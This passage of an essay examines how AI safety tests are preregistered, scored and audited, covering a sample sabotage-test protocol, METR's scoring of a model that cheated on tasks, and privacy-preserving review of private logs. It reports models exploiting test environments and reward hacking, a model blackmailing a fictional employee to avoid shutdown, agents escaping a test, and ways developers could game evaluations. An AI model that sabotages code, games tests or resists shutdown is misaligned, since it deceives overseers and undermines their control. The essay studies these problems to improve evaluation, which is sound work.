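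Filing a plan that nobody reviews seems to do much less. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of psychology studies, in which about 68% of findings were positive whether or not the researchers had filed an unreviewed plan with a registry. Wiseman and Watt then studied a registry for parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic powers. Its administrators question each plan for a confirmatory study and have asked for revisions to almost every submission. Results supported 16% of the hypotheses in the registered studies and 46.6% of those in unregistered studies from the same journals. Watt helped found the registry, and researchers with better methods may be more willing to use it, but the contrast between the two kinds of registry still suggests that scrutiny matters more than filing.

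Someone also has to compare the final report with the plan. Goldacre's team did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. In 58 of them, the researchers had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Across all 67 trials, researchers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them. The team wrote to the journals about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, so the journals could have done it themselves with modest effort.

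Comparing reports with plans reveals nothing about trials that researchers never publish. Finding those requires a complete list of trials, which the FDA has because companies seeking approval must submit all their mid- and late-stage trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) used the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that suggested success, and 3 were reported as negative or questionable. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared successful, while the FDA considered 51% of all 74 positive. The published results overstated the drugs' effect by 32%.

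Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer drugs in an update also titled *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. Researchers had openly reported 47% of the negative trials, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the update's count. The registration and reporting rules of 2005 and 2007, which came between the two groups, may have helped. Still, more than half of the negative trials for the newer drugs were missing from the journals or misleadingly described in them.

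An AI developer's unpublished test runs are like the missing antidepressant trials, except that no regulator has a complete record of them. A protocol can state how many runs are planned, but the evaluator needs the company's run logs to check whether there were others.

### A protocol for the sabotage test

A protocol for the invented company's sabotage test could fit on a page.

| Item | Rule fixed before the first run |
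|---|---|
| Question | Does this model sabotage code in more than 1% of runs? |
| Model version | The exact version that staff will use, identified by a fingerprint of its parameters. Any further training means a new test. |
| Effort to draw out sabotage | Coding tasks modelled on the company's own work, in which sabotage would help the model reach its assigned goal but nobody tells it to sabotage anything. It gets the tools, permissions and time that staff will give it. |
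| Number of runs | 300, each on a different task |
| Controls | 100 further runs on similar tasks that give the model no reason to sabotage |
| Grader | An automated grader that has caught at least 45 of 50 planted acts of sabotage before the test begins |
| Scoring | A run counts as sabotage if the model plants a security hole, or disables a check that the task gave it no reason to touch, even if it later repairs the damage. Two reviewers who don't know the running total read every flagged run and 50 unflagged ones. If they disagree, the run counts. |
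| Exclusions | Only runs that crash before the model's first action. Staff replace these and report how many there were. |
| Threshold | Four or more sabotaged runs, and the company holds the model back |
| Stopping rule | Staff complete all 300 runs before declaring a pass. They may stop at the fourth sabotaged run, because the model has then failed. |
| Retests | Only after a documented change to the model, on new tasks. The company reports every attempt. |
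| Amendments | The company and the external evaluator both sign and date each change and give a reason. After the first run, changes apply only to the next model. |
| Reporting | The company reports the result within 30 days, whatever it is. |

Under these rules, the crashed run counts because the model had already acted, so the company holds the model back. A different exclusion rule might have been just as defensible if the company had chosen it without knowing whom it would favour.

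Ordinary runs serve as controls because a grader may mistake an accidental bug for sabotage. If it flags 2% of the ordinary runs and 2% of the runs that tempt the model to sabotage, the flagged cases are probably accidental bugs.

A clean result is stronger evidence when it comes from more runs. If a model's true rate of sabotage is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% when *p* = 1%. So 300 clean runs give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, provided the runs are independent and similar to real work. Three hundred attempts at the same ten tasks would be much weaker evidence.

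However, the company's promise allows up to three sabotaged runs, and a model with three could have a true sabotage rate as high as 2.6%. A model that sabotages 2% of its work would pass this test about 15% of the time, down from 40% with 100 runs. A company that wanted more certainty would need more runs or a lower threshold.

The stopping rule can greatly change a model's chance of passing. Suppose staff looked at the score after every hundred runs and stopped as soon as it was 1% or lower. The same 2% model would then pass about 45% of the time, three times as often, even if staff reported every run honestly. Unlimited retests have a similar effect. With five attempts at the full 300-run test, the model would have about a 55% chance of passing at least once.

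Scoring gives a company still more choices, such as what counts as sabotage, how sure the grader must be, whether a refusal counts as a clean run, which crashed runs to drop, and whether damage that the model repaired should count. If each of these five choices independently had a 20% chance of turning a real breach into a pass, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A company that could choose after seeing the results would then usually find a way to pass. Real choices are correlated, because a lenient definition and a lenient grader tend to excuse the same runs. If all five always excused the same runs, the chance would be only 20%. The 67% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true figure for a test like this.

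### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a single scoring rule can matter. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used disallowed strategies, which METR calls cheating, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

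METR reports three results from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

The model had cheated so much on some of the long tasks that discarding the cheating attempts left no data for them, and METR learns the most about a capable model from those tasks. Even an exclusion rule that seems neutral can remove the most informative runs, so the protocol should also set how many exclusions make the test invalid.

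Because METR had a standard rule, no company or critic could accuse it of picking 11.3 hours for liking the number. But the number could still be wrong, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, and counting the attempt as a failure would then understate its ability. METR says it considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond the state of the art partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR gave all three figures, so readers could see how much the headline figure depended on one decision. A protocol can require evaluators to report the result under each scoring rule whenever two rules are both defensible.

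An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, had shown a smaller version of the same problem. Its estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified the successes it had gained by reward hacking. OpenAI describes this case in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, its 29 May 2026 guidance for outside testers, and tells evaluators to report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgment.

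OpenAI's guidance is mainly about what evaluators should report after a test, but it would also improve a protocol. It begins with the claim the evaluator wants to test. An evaluator may be estimating the most a model can do, testing how well safeguards resist attack, or comparing models under equal conditions. Each purpose needs a different harness, which is everything around the model that lets it carry out a task, such as its tools, memory and instructions for retrying after an error. An evaluator estimating the most a model can do should use the strongest credible harness, while one comparing two models should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both.

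The number of tokens (word fragments) a model may read and write during a test can change the result as much as scoring can. OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking skills in which raising this budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the largest budget. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens could have reported that the model was much less dangerous than it was.

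OpenAI also wants evaluators to check for refusals, broken tasks, sandbagging, and answers the model had seen in training or could look up. It gives outside testers specific advice on getting the best performance from its models, and wants those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding tool. This helps an evaluator who would otherwise use a weak setup, but it also gives the developer a say in how outsiders test its models. A dated protocol would at least show which parts of the advice the evaluator had accepted.

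The invented company is testing whether a model tends to sabotage code. This is a question of propensity, which none of the three kinds of claim covers, and OpenAI says in a footnote that its guidance does not try to settle how outsiders should evaluate propensities. A harness that makes a model as capable as possible may also change how it misbehaves. Evaluators therefore have the least agreed guidance on the protocol's row about drawing out sabotage, which is probably also the hardest row to write well.

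### What AI evaluators commit to in advance

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls preregistration (publicly fixing a test plan in advance) "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. But he registered a plan for his own study, to test six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold (software that splits up a task or has the model reason in steps). He collected 60,112 scored answers.

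The study shows why the plan should specify how answers will be scored. Gringras had a language model judge the open-ended answers. He also rescored answers by looking for keywords that signal a refusal, and this cruder method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Asking the same questions in an open-ended rather than a multiple-choice format also changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points, partly because the scoring methods differed. A company one percentage point from its threshold could therefore pass or fail because of the format alone.

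Gringras also had to change his plan when he realised that questions he had registered as a test of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, did not test a safety property. He added a proper sycophancy test in an addendum to the registration and kept the original questions as a comparison, so anyone can see what he first planned and what he changed. If he had simply replaced the questions, readers would have had to take his word that the old ones were faulty rather than inconvenient.

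Like a registry, a hash commitment can prove that a plan was written before the test. It is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file is altered even slightly. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a test of three leading models that used one. Before collecting any data, the researchers put their predictions, prompts, pass marks and grading scripts in a single file and recorded its fingerprint. Software recomputed the fingerprint whenever anyone changed the project. It also checked the model's name after every answer and stopped the test if the name was not the expected one. When the researchers find a real flaw in a plan after running the test, they leave the original file in place.

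A developer could use the same method without making its test questions public. It would publish only the file's fingerprint and give the file itself to the external evaluator, who could later confirm that the two match. The name check protects less against deception by the developer than against accidents, because the developer controls the name its server returns.

Other efforts cover parts of the problem. PREP-Eval, cited in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), is a proposed protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. Its manuscript was under review in 2025. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for how companies should report chemical and biological tests, which helps readers judge a test once it is over.

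None of these works names a body that approves the protocol of an AI safety test before the test runs. Gringras filed his plan with the Open Science Framework, a site that dates and stores plans without having to approve them. AI evaluators therefore have a registry, as medical researchers do, but no ethics committee or regulator to question the plans they file. Evidence from psychology suggests that this kind of review is more useful than registration.

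*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies should first have to share their own safety results. Independent bodies would later run tests too, and regulators could eventually use those tests to decide whether a company may deploy a high-risk model. If the tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more safeguards, further training or more tests. The regulator would be approving the release and would not necessarily see the test plan beforehand. It would still need the plan to be fixed before testing, because a company that may run more tests after each failure will eventually pass by luck.

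### Objections to fixing tests in advance

Developers can reasonably object that their models change too fast for the protocol to be fixed in advance. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a company may update a model every week. If each update needed a newly agreed protocol, the evaluator would always be testing an outdated model.

Researchers who use a language model to label data can p-hack, or try one analysis after another until they get the result they want, by rewording the prompt or changing the settings. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes using the frequent release of new models to guard against this. Researchers would settle the procedure on current models, register it with a precise rule for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model released. They couldn't tune the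 procedure to that model because it wouldn't exist yet when they registered.

Thomas and colleagues tested whether a setup that produced a false finding on one model would do so again on the next model released. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, language models had to say whether scientific peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. Public AI models were not yet widely available then, so any setup that labelled 3% or more of the reviews as AI-written had produced a false finding. Across 11 setups and 20 models, the false finding did not recur on the next model in 73.9% of cases on this task and 72.7% on the other. The researchers had also registered their own experiment in March 2026. Seven setups had produced false findings before the registration date, and six of them did not do so on the first eligible model afterwards.

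The invented company could adopt the idea by agreeing on one protocol for all its coding models before it trains the next one. The method would probably protect it less well than those figures suggest. A developer tests only its own models, and for models from a single provider, Thomas and colleagues could guarantee only that the method stopped at least half of the manipulated results. Unlike a researcher, the developer also controls the training, so if it knows the tasks in a registered test, it can train the next model on them. The company should therefore commit to the rules early and let the evaluator choose the tasks after training ends.

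Another objection is that exploration finds dangers no plan would have included. Nobody wrote a protocol predicting that agents would escape a test and break into Hugging Face. Researchers who study scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, often work by trying scenarios until something alarming happens. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Aengus Lynch, who led a study at Anthropic in which a model threatened to expose a fictional employee's affair to avoid being shut down. Lynch, who wanted a shocking demonstration, said his team kept closing off the model's other options until the harmful one was its best choice.

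*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, criticises research on AI scheming by comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers who had raised the animals noted down the most impressive signs and had no agreed account of what would count as language. The excitement faded after one of them, Herb Terrace, recorded every exchange with his chimp Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues argue that work on scheming has similar faults. It relies too much on anecdote, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, and has unclear theory. They add that not every study has these faults, and that they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

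Some of the researchers the institute criticised accept part of this. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that he felt lumped in with weaker work, and the institute had praised the controls in a paper he led. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of the blackmail study, wished machine learning researchers had more training in experimental design, but he thought AI changes so fast that the field would also still need quicker, less rigorous exploration. The institute's researchers now define their hypotheses before they design the experiments.

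I find no real conflict here once the two kinds of work have different jobs.

A demonstration like Lynch's shows that a model can blackmail someone in some circumstances. It doesn't estimate how often the model would do so at work, so it can't be checked against a 1% threshold. Evaluators can explore freely first, write what they find into the protocol, and then run the fixed test on fresh tasks. If they notice something new during the fixed test, they can report it as an unplanned observation and plan to test for it in the next model.

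The last objection concerns whoever approves the plans. If approval is slow, a company may fall weeks behind a competitor that isn't waiting for it. An approver can also grow too close to the companies it oversees, or fail to enforce its own rules, as the medical journals did when they endorsed CONSORT and then rejected letters about breaches of it. The parapsychology registry has handled about a hundred plans since 2012, and Wiseman and Watt doubt that a large registry could review every plan as closely. They suggest smaller registries run by people who work in a particular field.

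The external evaluator who will run or check the test could also review the protocol, and approving one protocol for a whole series of models would limit the work. But that evaluator may depend on the company for access and be reluctant to insist on a harder test. Publishing the protocol, or as much of it as is safe, would let others object. A company that refuses any review can still publish a fingerprint of its plan in minutes. This would show that the company had not changed the test to fit the result, but the test could still consist of 300 tasks that give no model a reason to sabotage anything.

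## Getting evaluation code approved and run on private logs

Suppose the invented company also promises to search each month's internal agent transcripts for sabotage, and an external evaluator wants to repeat the search. The company won't let the transcripts leave its servers because they contain its source code. In the usual arrangement, the evaluator writes the search code using fake or public data, the company reviews the code and runs it on the real transcripts, and the evaluator receives only results the company has checked.

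The company therefore decides whether the program may run (code approval) and which results may leave (output review). It needs both controls to protect real secrets, but if it makes both decisions alone, it can also keep an evaluator from learning that the company broke its promise.

### Sending the program to the data

The US government already lets outside researchers submit code to be reviewed and run on private data. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a 2023 proposal from a nonprofit that builds software for studying private data, describes how this works at the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. Approved researchers enter a secure building without their own electronics, analyse the data on the building's computers, hand their code to a staff analyst and leave without any results. If the request passes review, a staff member runs the code and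 sends them the output.

Travelling to a building for every question is slow. A company could instead offer a remote interface that answers a fixed set of questions, but the company would choose those questions. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a description on the UK government's website of OpenMined's software, notes that a company could refuse any question its interface doesn't cover by citing the cost of extending the interface.

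OpenMined proposed a "flexible query API", an interface that outsiders can extend with their own code:

1. The company loads its log onto a server, along with a mock copy that has the same size and columns but invented contents.
2. The evaluator downloads the mock copy, writes a program that runs on it, and submits the program with a description of the project.
3. The company reads the program, tries it on the mock copy and discusses any changes.
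4. If the company approves, the program runs on the real log and the evaluator downloads the result.

OpenMined's tutorial applies this to 100 rows of text from GPT-2, an early language model, with a program that measures how toxic the text is. The company runs the program on the real log and can see the result before it accepts the request. This is harmless in a demonstration, but in a real audit, a company that disliked the result could reject the request as unsuitable, and the evaluator would never know there had been a result. The company should have to approve or refuse the code before running it on real data.

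Mock data shows the evaluator the log's structure but not what people or models actually write in it. For example, a program that searches for the word "override" will run on the mock copy without an error even if the company's agents never use that word.

OpenMined has tried the procedure on a working product. In 2023 the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand to combat extremist content online, arranged for outside researchers to study the algorithm that recommends videos on Dailymotion, a French video site. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the study. Dailymotion loaded a table linking each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm had recommended it, and gave the researchers mock data. To test whether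 the algorithm favoured suggestive videos, the researchers submitted code with an explanation of their method. Dailymotion approved the code, and the researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content.

Because the researchers never saw the data, Dailymotion did not need an extensive legal review. But a record of which videos an algorithm recommends is much less sensitive than a person's conversations with a chatbot. The result was also favorable to Dailymotion, so the case doesn't show how a company behaves when it expects a bad result. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has since worked with OpenMined on a demonstration in which outsiders queried a non-public training dataset.

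### How Anthropic Insights works

The largest trial on a chatbot's logs took place at Anthropic in 2026, when three outside groups used Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly named Clio, to study conversations with Claude. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by outsiders of an AI company's own usage data. Most of the evaluation code consisted of questions in ordinary English.

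A researcher writes a question, such as "What task is the user working on?", and Claude answers it for every conversation in a sample. If the question has fixed answers, the software counts how many conversations received each answer. If the question is open-ended, the software groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a title and short description for each cluster. The researcher sees the descriptions and counts but not the conversations themselves.

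*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool with four layers of privacy protection. The tool prompts Claude to leave private details out of its answers, and then out of the cluster descriptions. It drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Finally, Claude reads the descriptions and removes clusters that still contain private information. Running the tool on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81.

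To test the tool's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. The tool put 94% of them into the right broad topic category, compared with 5% for guessing. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers not to cite such figures for questions that ask Claude to judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, because the 2024 study did not validate those judgments. The warning would apply to most of the questions an evaluator asks when checking a safety promise, since they would mostly be about the model's behaviour.

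### The pilot, step by step

Anthropic began working with the three groups in February 2026. It chose groups it already knew and trusted, and sent them a guide to the tool. Each group signed an agreement and submitted a proposal with its research questions and a configuration (the full set of questions and settings for the tool).

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which uses the tool for its own research, then helped each group revise its configuration. Anthropic describes this help as technical. The company also assessed the proposals for legal risk, but says it did not steer them based on whether the findings would make it look good.

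Next, the team ran the configurations on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI chatbots. The groups could check the tool's answers against the text of the conversations and change their questions one last time. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final versions against the standards they apply to the company's own research.

Anthropic waited until then to run the questions on about 250,000 real conversations for each group, all from April and May 2026. The sample excluded business customers and anyone who used Claude through its programming interface. For METR, Anthropic used data from Claude Code, its coding agent, and only from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models.

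Anthropic staff read every cluster description before releasing it. They checked for errors and threats to privacy or safety, and gave a brief reason for anything they changed or withheld. The percentages below cover the open-ended clusters.

| Group | Conversations studied | Subject | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | How people divide work with Claude | 1.9% | 4.28% |
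| Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | How users feel, and how that relates to Claude's behaviour | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 from Claude Code | How much time coding agents save | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one question whose results Anthropic removed entirely, because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters.

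The groups then had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a first write-up. Anthropic reviewed the write-ups for accuracy and asked for some corrections to how they described its tool. It also published the exact outputs it had given the groups, so other researchers can check the groups' conclusions against them.

The agreements limited Anthropic's review to four subjects: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. It had no other say over the findings, so the groups could publish results it found inconvenient. These limits are better than none, but "confidential information" could cover most of what an evaluator would want to know about a company's safety work, and Anthropic staff made the final decisions about what to share.

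The redactions were small, but they covered material that an evaluator would want. Anthropic shared most clusters describing misuse but withheld details of how users had got around its safeguards, since publishing them would help other people do the same. Yet if Anthropic claimed that its safeguards stopped a certain kind of request, those clusters would be the best evidence against the claim. In Stanford's results, the redacted clusters were more than twice as large as the average cluster. An evaluator checking safeguards would need a way to see such material without publishing it.

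None of the three studies was designed to check whether Anthropic had kept its safety promises. Stanford's and METR's findings are about how people use Claude. Stanford found that over half of the conversations involved delegating consequential work, and METR's early results suggest that newer models save users more time. The sample covered only consumer accounts, so it could not have been used to test a promise about internal use. The pilot is evidence that a company can let outsiders use private logs to answer their own questions, but these questions gave Anthropic little reason to refuse.

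### Questions that worked only on public data

Some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic explains that WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's usual traffic. When its own researchers use the tool, they spend weeks rewording questions until the categories make sense. The outside groups couldn't do this, because Anthropic would have had to repeat the privacy review before showing them each new set of results.

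The researchers also couldn't read the underlying conversations to find labeling errors. According to Anthropic, the tool may label conversations "uncritical sycophancy" when Claude merely agreed with the user, but a researcher would naturally take the label to mean that Claude flattered them. The tool may also label a correct answer "overconfidence" because Claude gave it without hedging.

Part of this exaggeration comes from the tool's instructions, which encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly. This helps Claude find real harms but also causes more false alarms. The wording of a question can make the problem worse. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one, however trivial. Anthropic recommends adding a "nothing notable" option.

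Anthropic also advises against using the size of an open-ended cluster to measure how common a behaviour is, and recommends questions with fixed answers instead. Two runs on the same data will group the conversations differently, and each conversation can belong to only one cluster, even though about 10% cover several topics.

In a safety evaluation, these errors could favour either side. An evaluator might accuse a company of widespread sycophancy based only on a label, or the company might dismiss a real problem by claiming the label is exaggerated. Neither could settle the dispute without reading some of the conversations. Someone who already has permission to read them could check a random sample from each cluster and report how many fit the label. That person would have to apply the evaluator's written definition and should not work for the team whose model is being evaluated.

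The pilot was also slow. When Anthropic published its account in August, six months after the pilot began, only Stanford had finished its write-up. Anthropic calls the process resource-intensive and has not decided whether it can expand the pilot. Six months may be acceptable for a study of how people use chatbots, but a company that releases a new model every few months would replace a model before the evaluator reported on it.

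### Whether the results protect users

Before publishing the clusters, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify a user or find some other breach of the company's privacy threat model. The threat model defines who might attack the data, what they might know and what would count as success. An attacker would succeed by linking a named person to a conversation, learning a sensitive fact about someone, or exposing a small group or an organisation's private plans.

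The specialists did not manage any of these, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't count this as a breach, since the link exposed no person or organisation, but it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster.

Two weeks without a successful attack is useful evidence about these clusters but weaker evidence about the tool, because the specialists tested only attacks that the threat model covered. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of the tool on their own computers and recovered medical details from up to 65% of the artificial conversations they targeted. They argue that Imperial's test does not rule out their attack, which relies on someone adding material to the data the tool analyses. Anthropic considered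 that possibility and judged it too difficult to be a serious risk, partly because it publishes a sample's dates only after the study. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know more about a study than a stranger would. Nobody has shown that the attack works on Anthropic's live system, but the disagreement is a good reason to review code and outputs carefully when more outsiders gain access.

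### A behaviour too rare to appear

The minimum cluster size protects users by hiding anything that only a few of them did. It also hides rare behaviour by the model, which an evaluator may be looking for.

Suppose a model sabotages a user's code once in every 50,000 conversations. A sample of 250,000 will contain about five cases and has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one. If the minimum cluster size is, for illustration, 50, five cases are too few to form a cluster that the evaluator is allowed to see. Anthropic also merges some small clusters, so the cases might instead end up in a larger one whose description does not mention sabotage. Either way, the evaluator would see no sign of the sabotage.

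A large enough sample would help. With 2.5 million conversations, the expected number of cases is 50, so the chance of reaching the minimum is about even. For a 95% chance, the evaluator would need about 3.1 million conversations, and the tool would have to put every case in the same cluster. Processing that many would cost only about $1,500 at the 2024 rate. Human review is the more serious constraint, because staff would have many more clusters to read.

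The evaluator could also ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model sabotaged the user's code. The tool would suppress the "yes" category because it contains only five conversations. But an evaluator who knows that 249,995 of the 250,000 conversations received a "no" can work out the suppressed count by subtraction. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers can sometimes recover suppressed counts this way, and does not treat it as a privacy harm unless it exposes someone.

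Such a count would be reliable only if Claude made almost no mistakes. Suppose it wrongly answers "yes" for one in every thousand innocent conversations, which would be a very good error rate. It would then flag about 250 innocent conversations along with the five real cases. The category would be large enough to publish, but only about 2% of it would be sabotage. Someone would have to read all the flagged conversations to learn whether any of them were real sabotage.

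The evaluator and the company should therefore agree on a different output rule for rare, serious behaviour. The program could release the number of flagged transcripts, however small, without releasing any text. A reader accepted by both sides would open the flagged transcripts on the company's servers and report how many actually showed the behaviour. A count of five sabotaged programs is unlikely to identify anyone, although the company would still have to check that the question itself did not single out a person.

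There is less reason to set a minimum count for results from internal agent transcripts, because the people in them are mostly the company's employees. If counts below 50 were withheld, an evaluator checking Apollo Research's claim that no model attempted subversion during internal use at OpenAI could not tell 49 attempts from none.

### What the approver can do with the code

A company has good reasons to read an outsider's program before running it. The program might print the first hundred conversations in the logs, by mistake or on purpose, or use so much computing power that it disrupts other work. But the company's reviewer also learns from the code what the evaluator is looking for.

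The simplest way for a company to block a question is to refuse it, and Beers and Toner point out that OpenMined's procedure has so far let the owner refuse every question. A company can also keep requesting revisions until the evaluator runs out of time. More subtly, it can suggest a narrower question. Suppose the evaluator's program flags every change that disables a check, and the invented company proposes counting only changes to files that its staff have marked as security-critical. This could be sensible advice from people who know the software, or it could exclude the cases the company is worried about. The company will find it harder to change the definition of sabotage during code review if the protocol already contains one.

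A company that sees an evaluator's program in advance cannot change what its models did last month, but it could run the program privately, see the result and offer a different month's logs. It could also train its next model to avoid the pattern the program detects, so that next month's search finds nothing. The evaluator can prevent some of this by fixing the dates and type of logs before submitting any code. Cryptographic records can help show whether the company later changed the logs.

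A developer can prepare more easily for a test of a model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) compares the problem to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Software in Volkswagen's cars recognised the official test from the steering wheel position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, and changed how the emission controls worked when the car was on the road. Volkswagen could do this because it knew the test conditions in detail. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when an outside test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

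### Keeping the evaluator's questions private

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that evaluators need privacy as well as developers. They define the problem in terms of what each side knows, wants to keep private and needs from the other. Call the developer *M* and the evaluator *E*. *P* is the set of things that a party wants to keep private, and *R* is the set of things that it needs to learn from the other party. There is a mutual privacy problem when both of these overlaps contain something:

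*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

In the sabotage search, the evaluator needs to learn something from transcripts that the company wants to keep private. The company also needs to know that the evaluator's program won't leak the company's source code, but the evaluator wants to keep the program's search rules private. OpenMined's 2023 proposal addresses the first conflict but not the second, because the company reads all of the evaluator's code.

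Bucknall and colleagues also accept two arguments for openness. Secret methods are harder for other people to criticise, and a bad evaluator could use the secrecy to avoid scrutiny. Developers may also know how best to test their own models. After METR tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said that it could have helped find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the method. In response, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that developers could share more information about their models without seeing the tests. They think the independence may be worth the time evaluators might spend rediscovering things the developer already knows.

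In OpenMined's other case study, it tried to protect both sides with hardware. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip that can keep its contents secret even from the machine's owner and prove which program it is running. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The trial used only public material, with GPT-2 in place of one of Anthropic's models and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions.

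Both organisations read and signed the evaluation code, then sent the model and the questions to the enclave. With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes, of which just over one minute was computing time. Agreeing on the code therefore took most of the time, even though the trial involved no secrets. A review involving real secrets would probably take much longer. The evaluator also learned the model's architecture, which companies usually refuse to reveal.

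Google DeepMind used the same approach with real secrets in August 2026, on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the evaluators could not see the model's parameters and Google could not see their prompts. Google could not see the model's responses either, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The auditing institute AVERI tested the model with private questions from MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in the country (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026).

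This solves much of the problem for an evaluator who wants to send secret questions to a private model. In a search of private logs, however, the program itself may contain the secret. An evaluator searching for sabotage may need to hide only the rules in the code that decide which transcripts look suspicious. In the 2024 trial, the institute could hide its biology questions, but Anthropic still read the code that sent them to the model. Beers and Toner reported in 2025 that OpenMined was developing a way for researchers to keep their code private too.

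A company might reasonably refuse to run unread code on its users' conversations. Limiting the output would reduce the risk. A program that can return only a whole number from 0 to 250,000 can reveal at most about 18 bits of information, roughly two letters of ordinary text, which is too little to reveal a whole conversation. But a single bit is enough to answer an intrusive question, such as whether a particular person had discussed bankruptcy, so somebody other than the evaluator still has to read the code.

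### Rules for approving and refusing code

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that this reader could be a neutral intermediary instead of a company employee. The intermediary can see the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. For example, the intermediary could confirm to the company that the sabotage search leaks no source code, without revealing what the search looks for. This needs no new technology, but companies would have to give up some control.

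The two sides would also have to find a suitable reviewer. OpenMined argued in 2023 that the people who know enough about an industry to protect its data usually work in it, and so have interests of their own. The people best able to review AI evaluation code tend to work for developers, or for evaluators who want developers' business. Each side could propose a list of reviewers and accept only someone on both lists. They could pay the reviewer from a shared fund, whatever the outcome.

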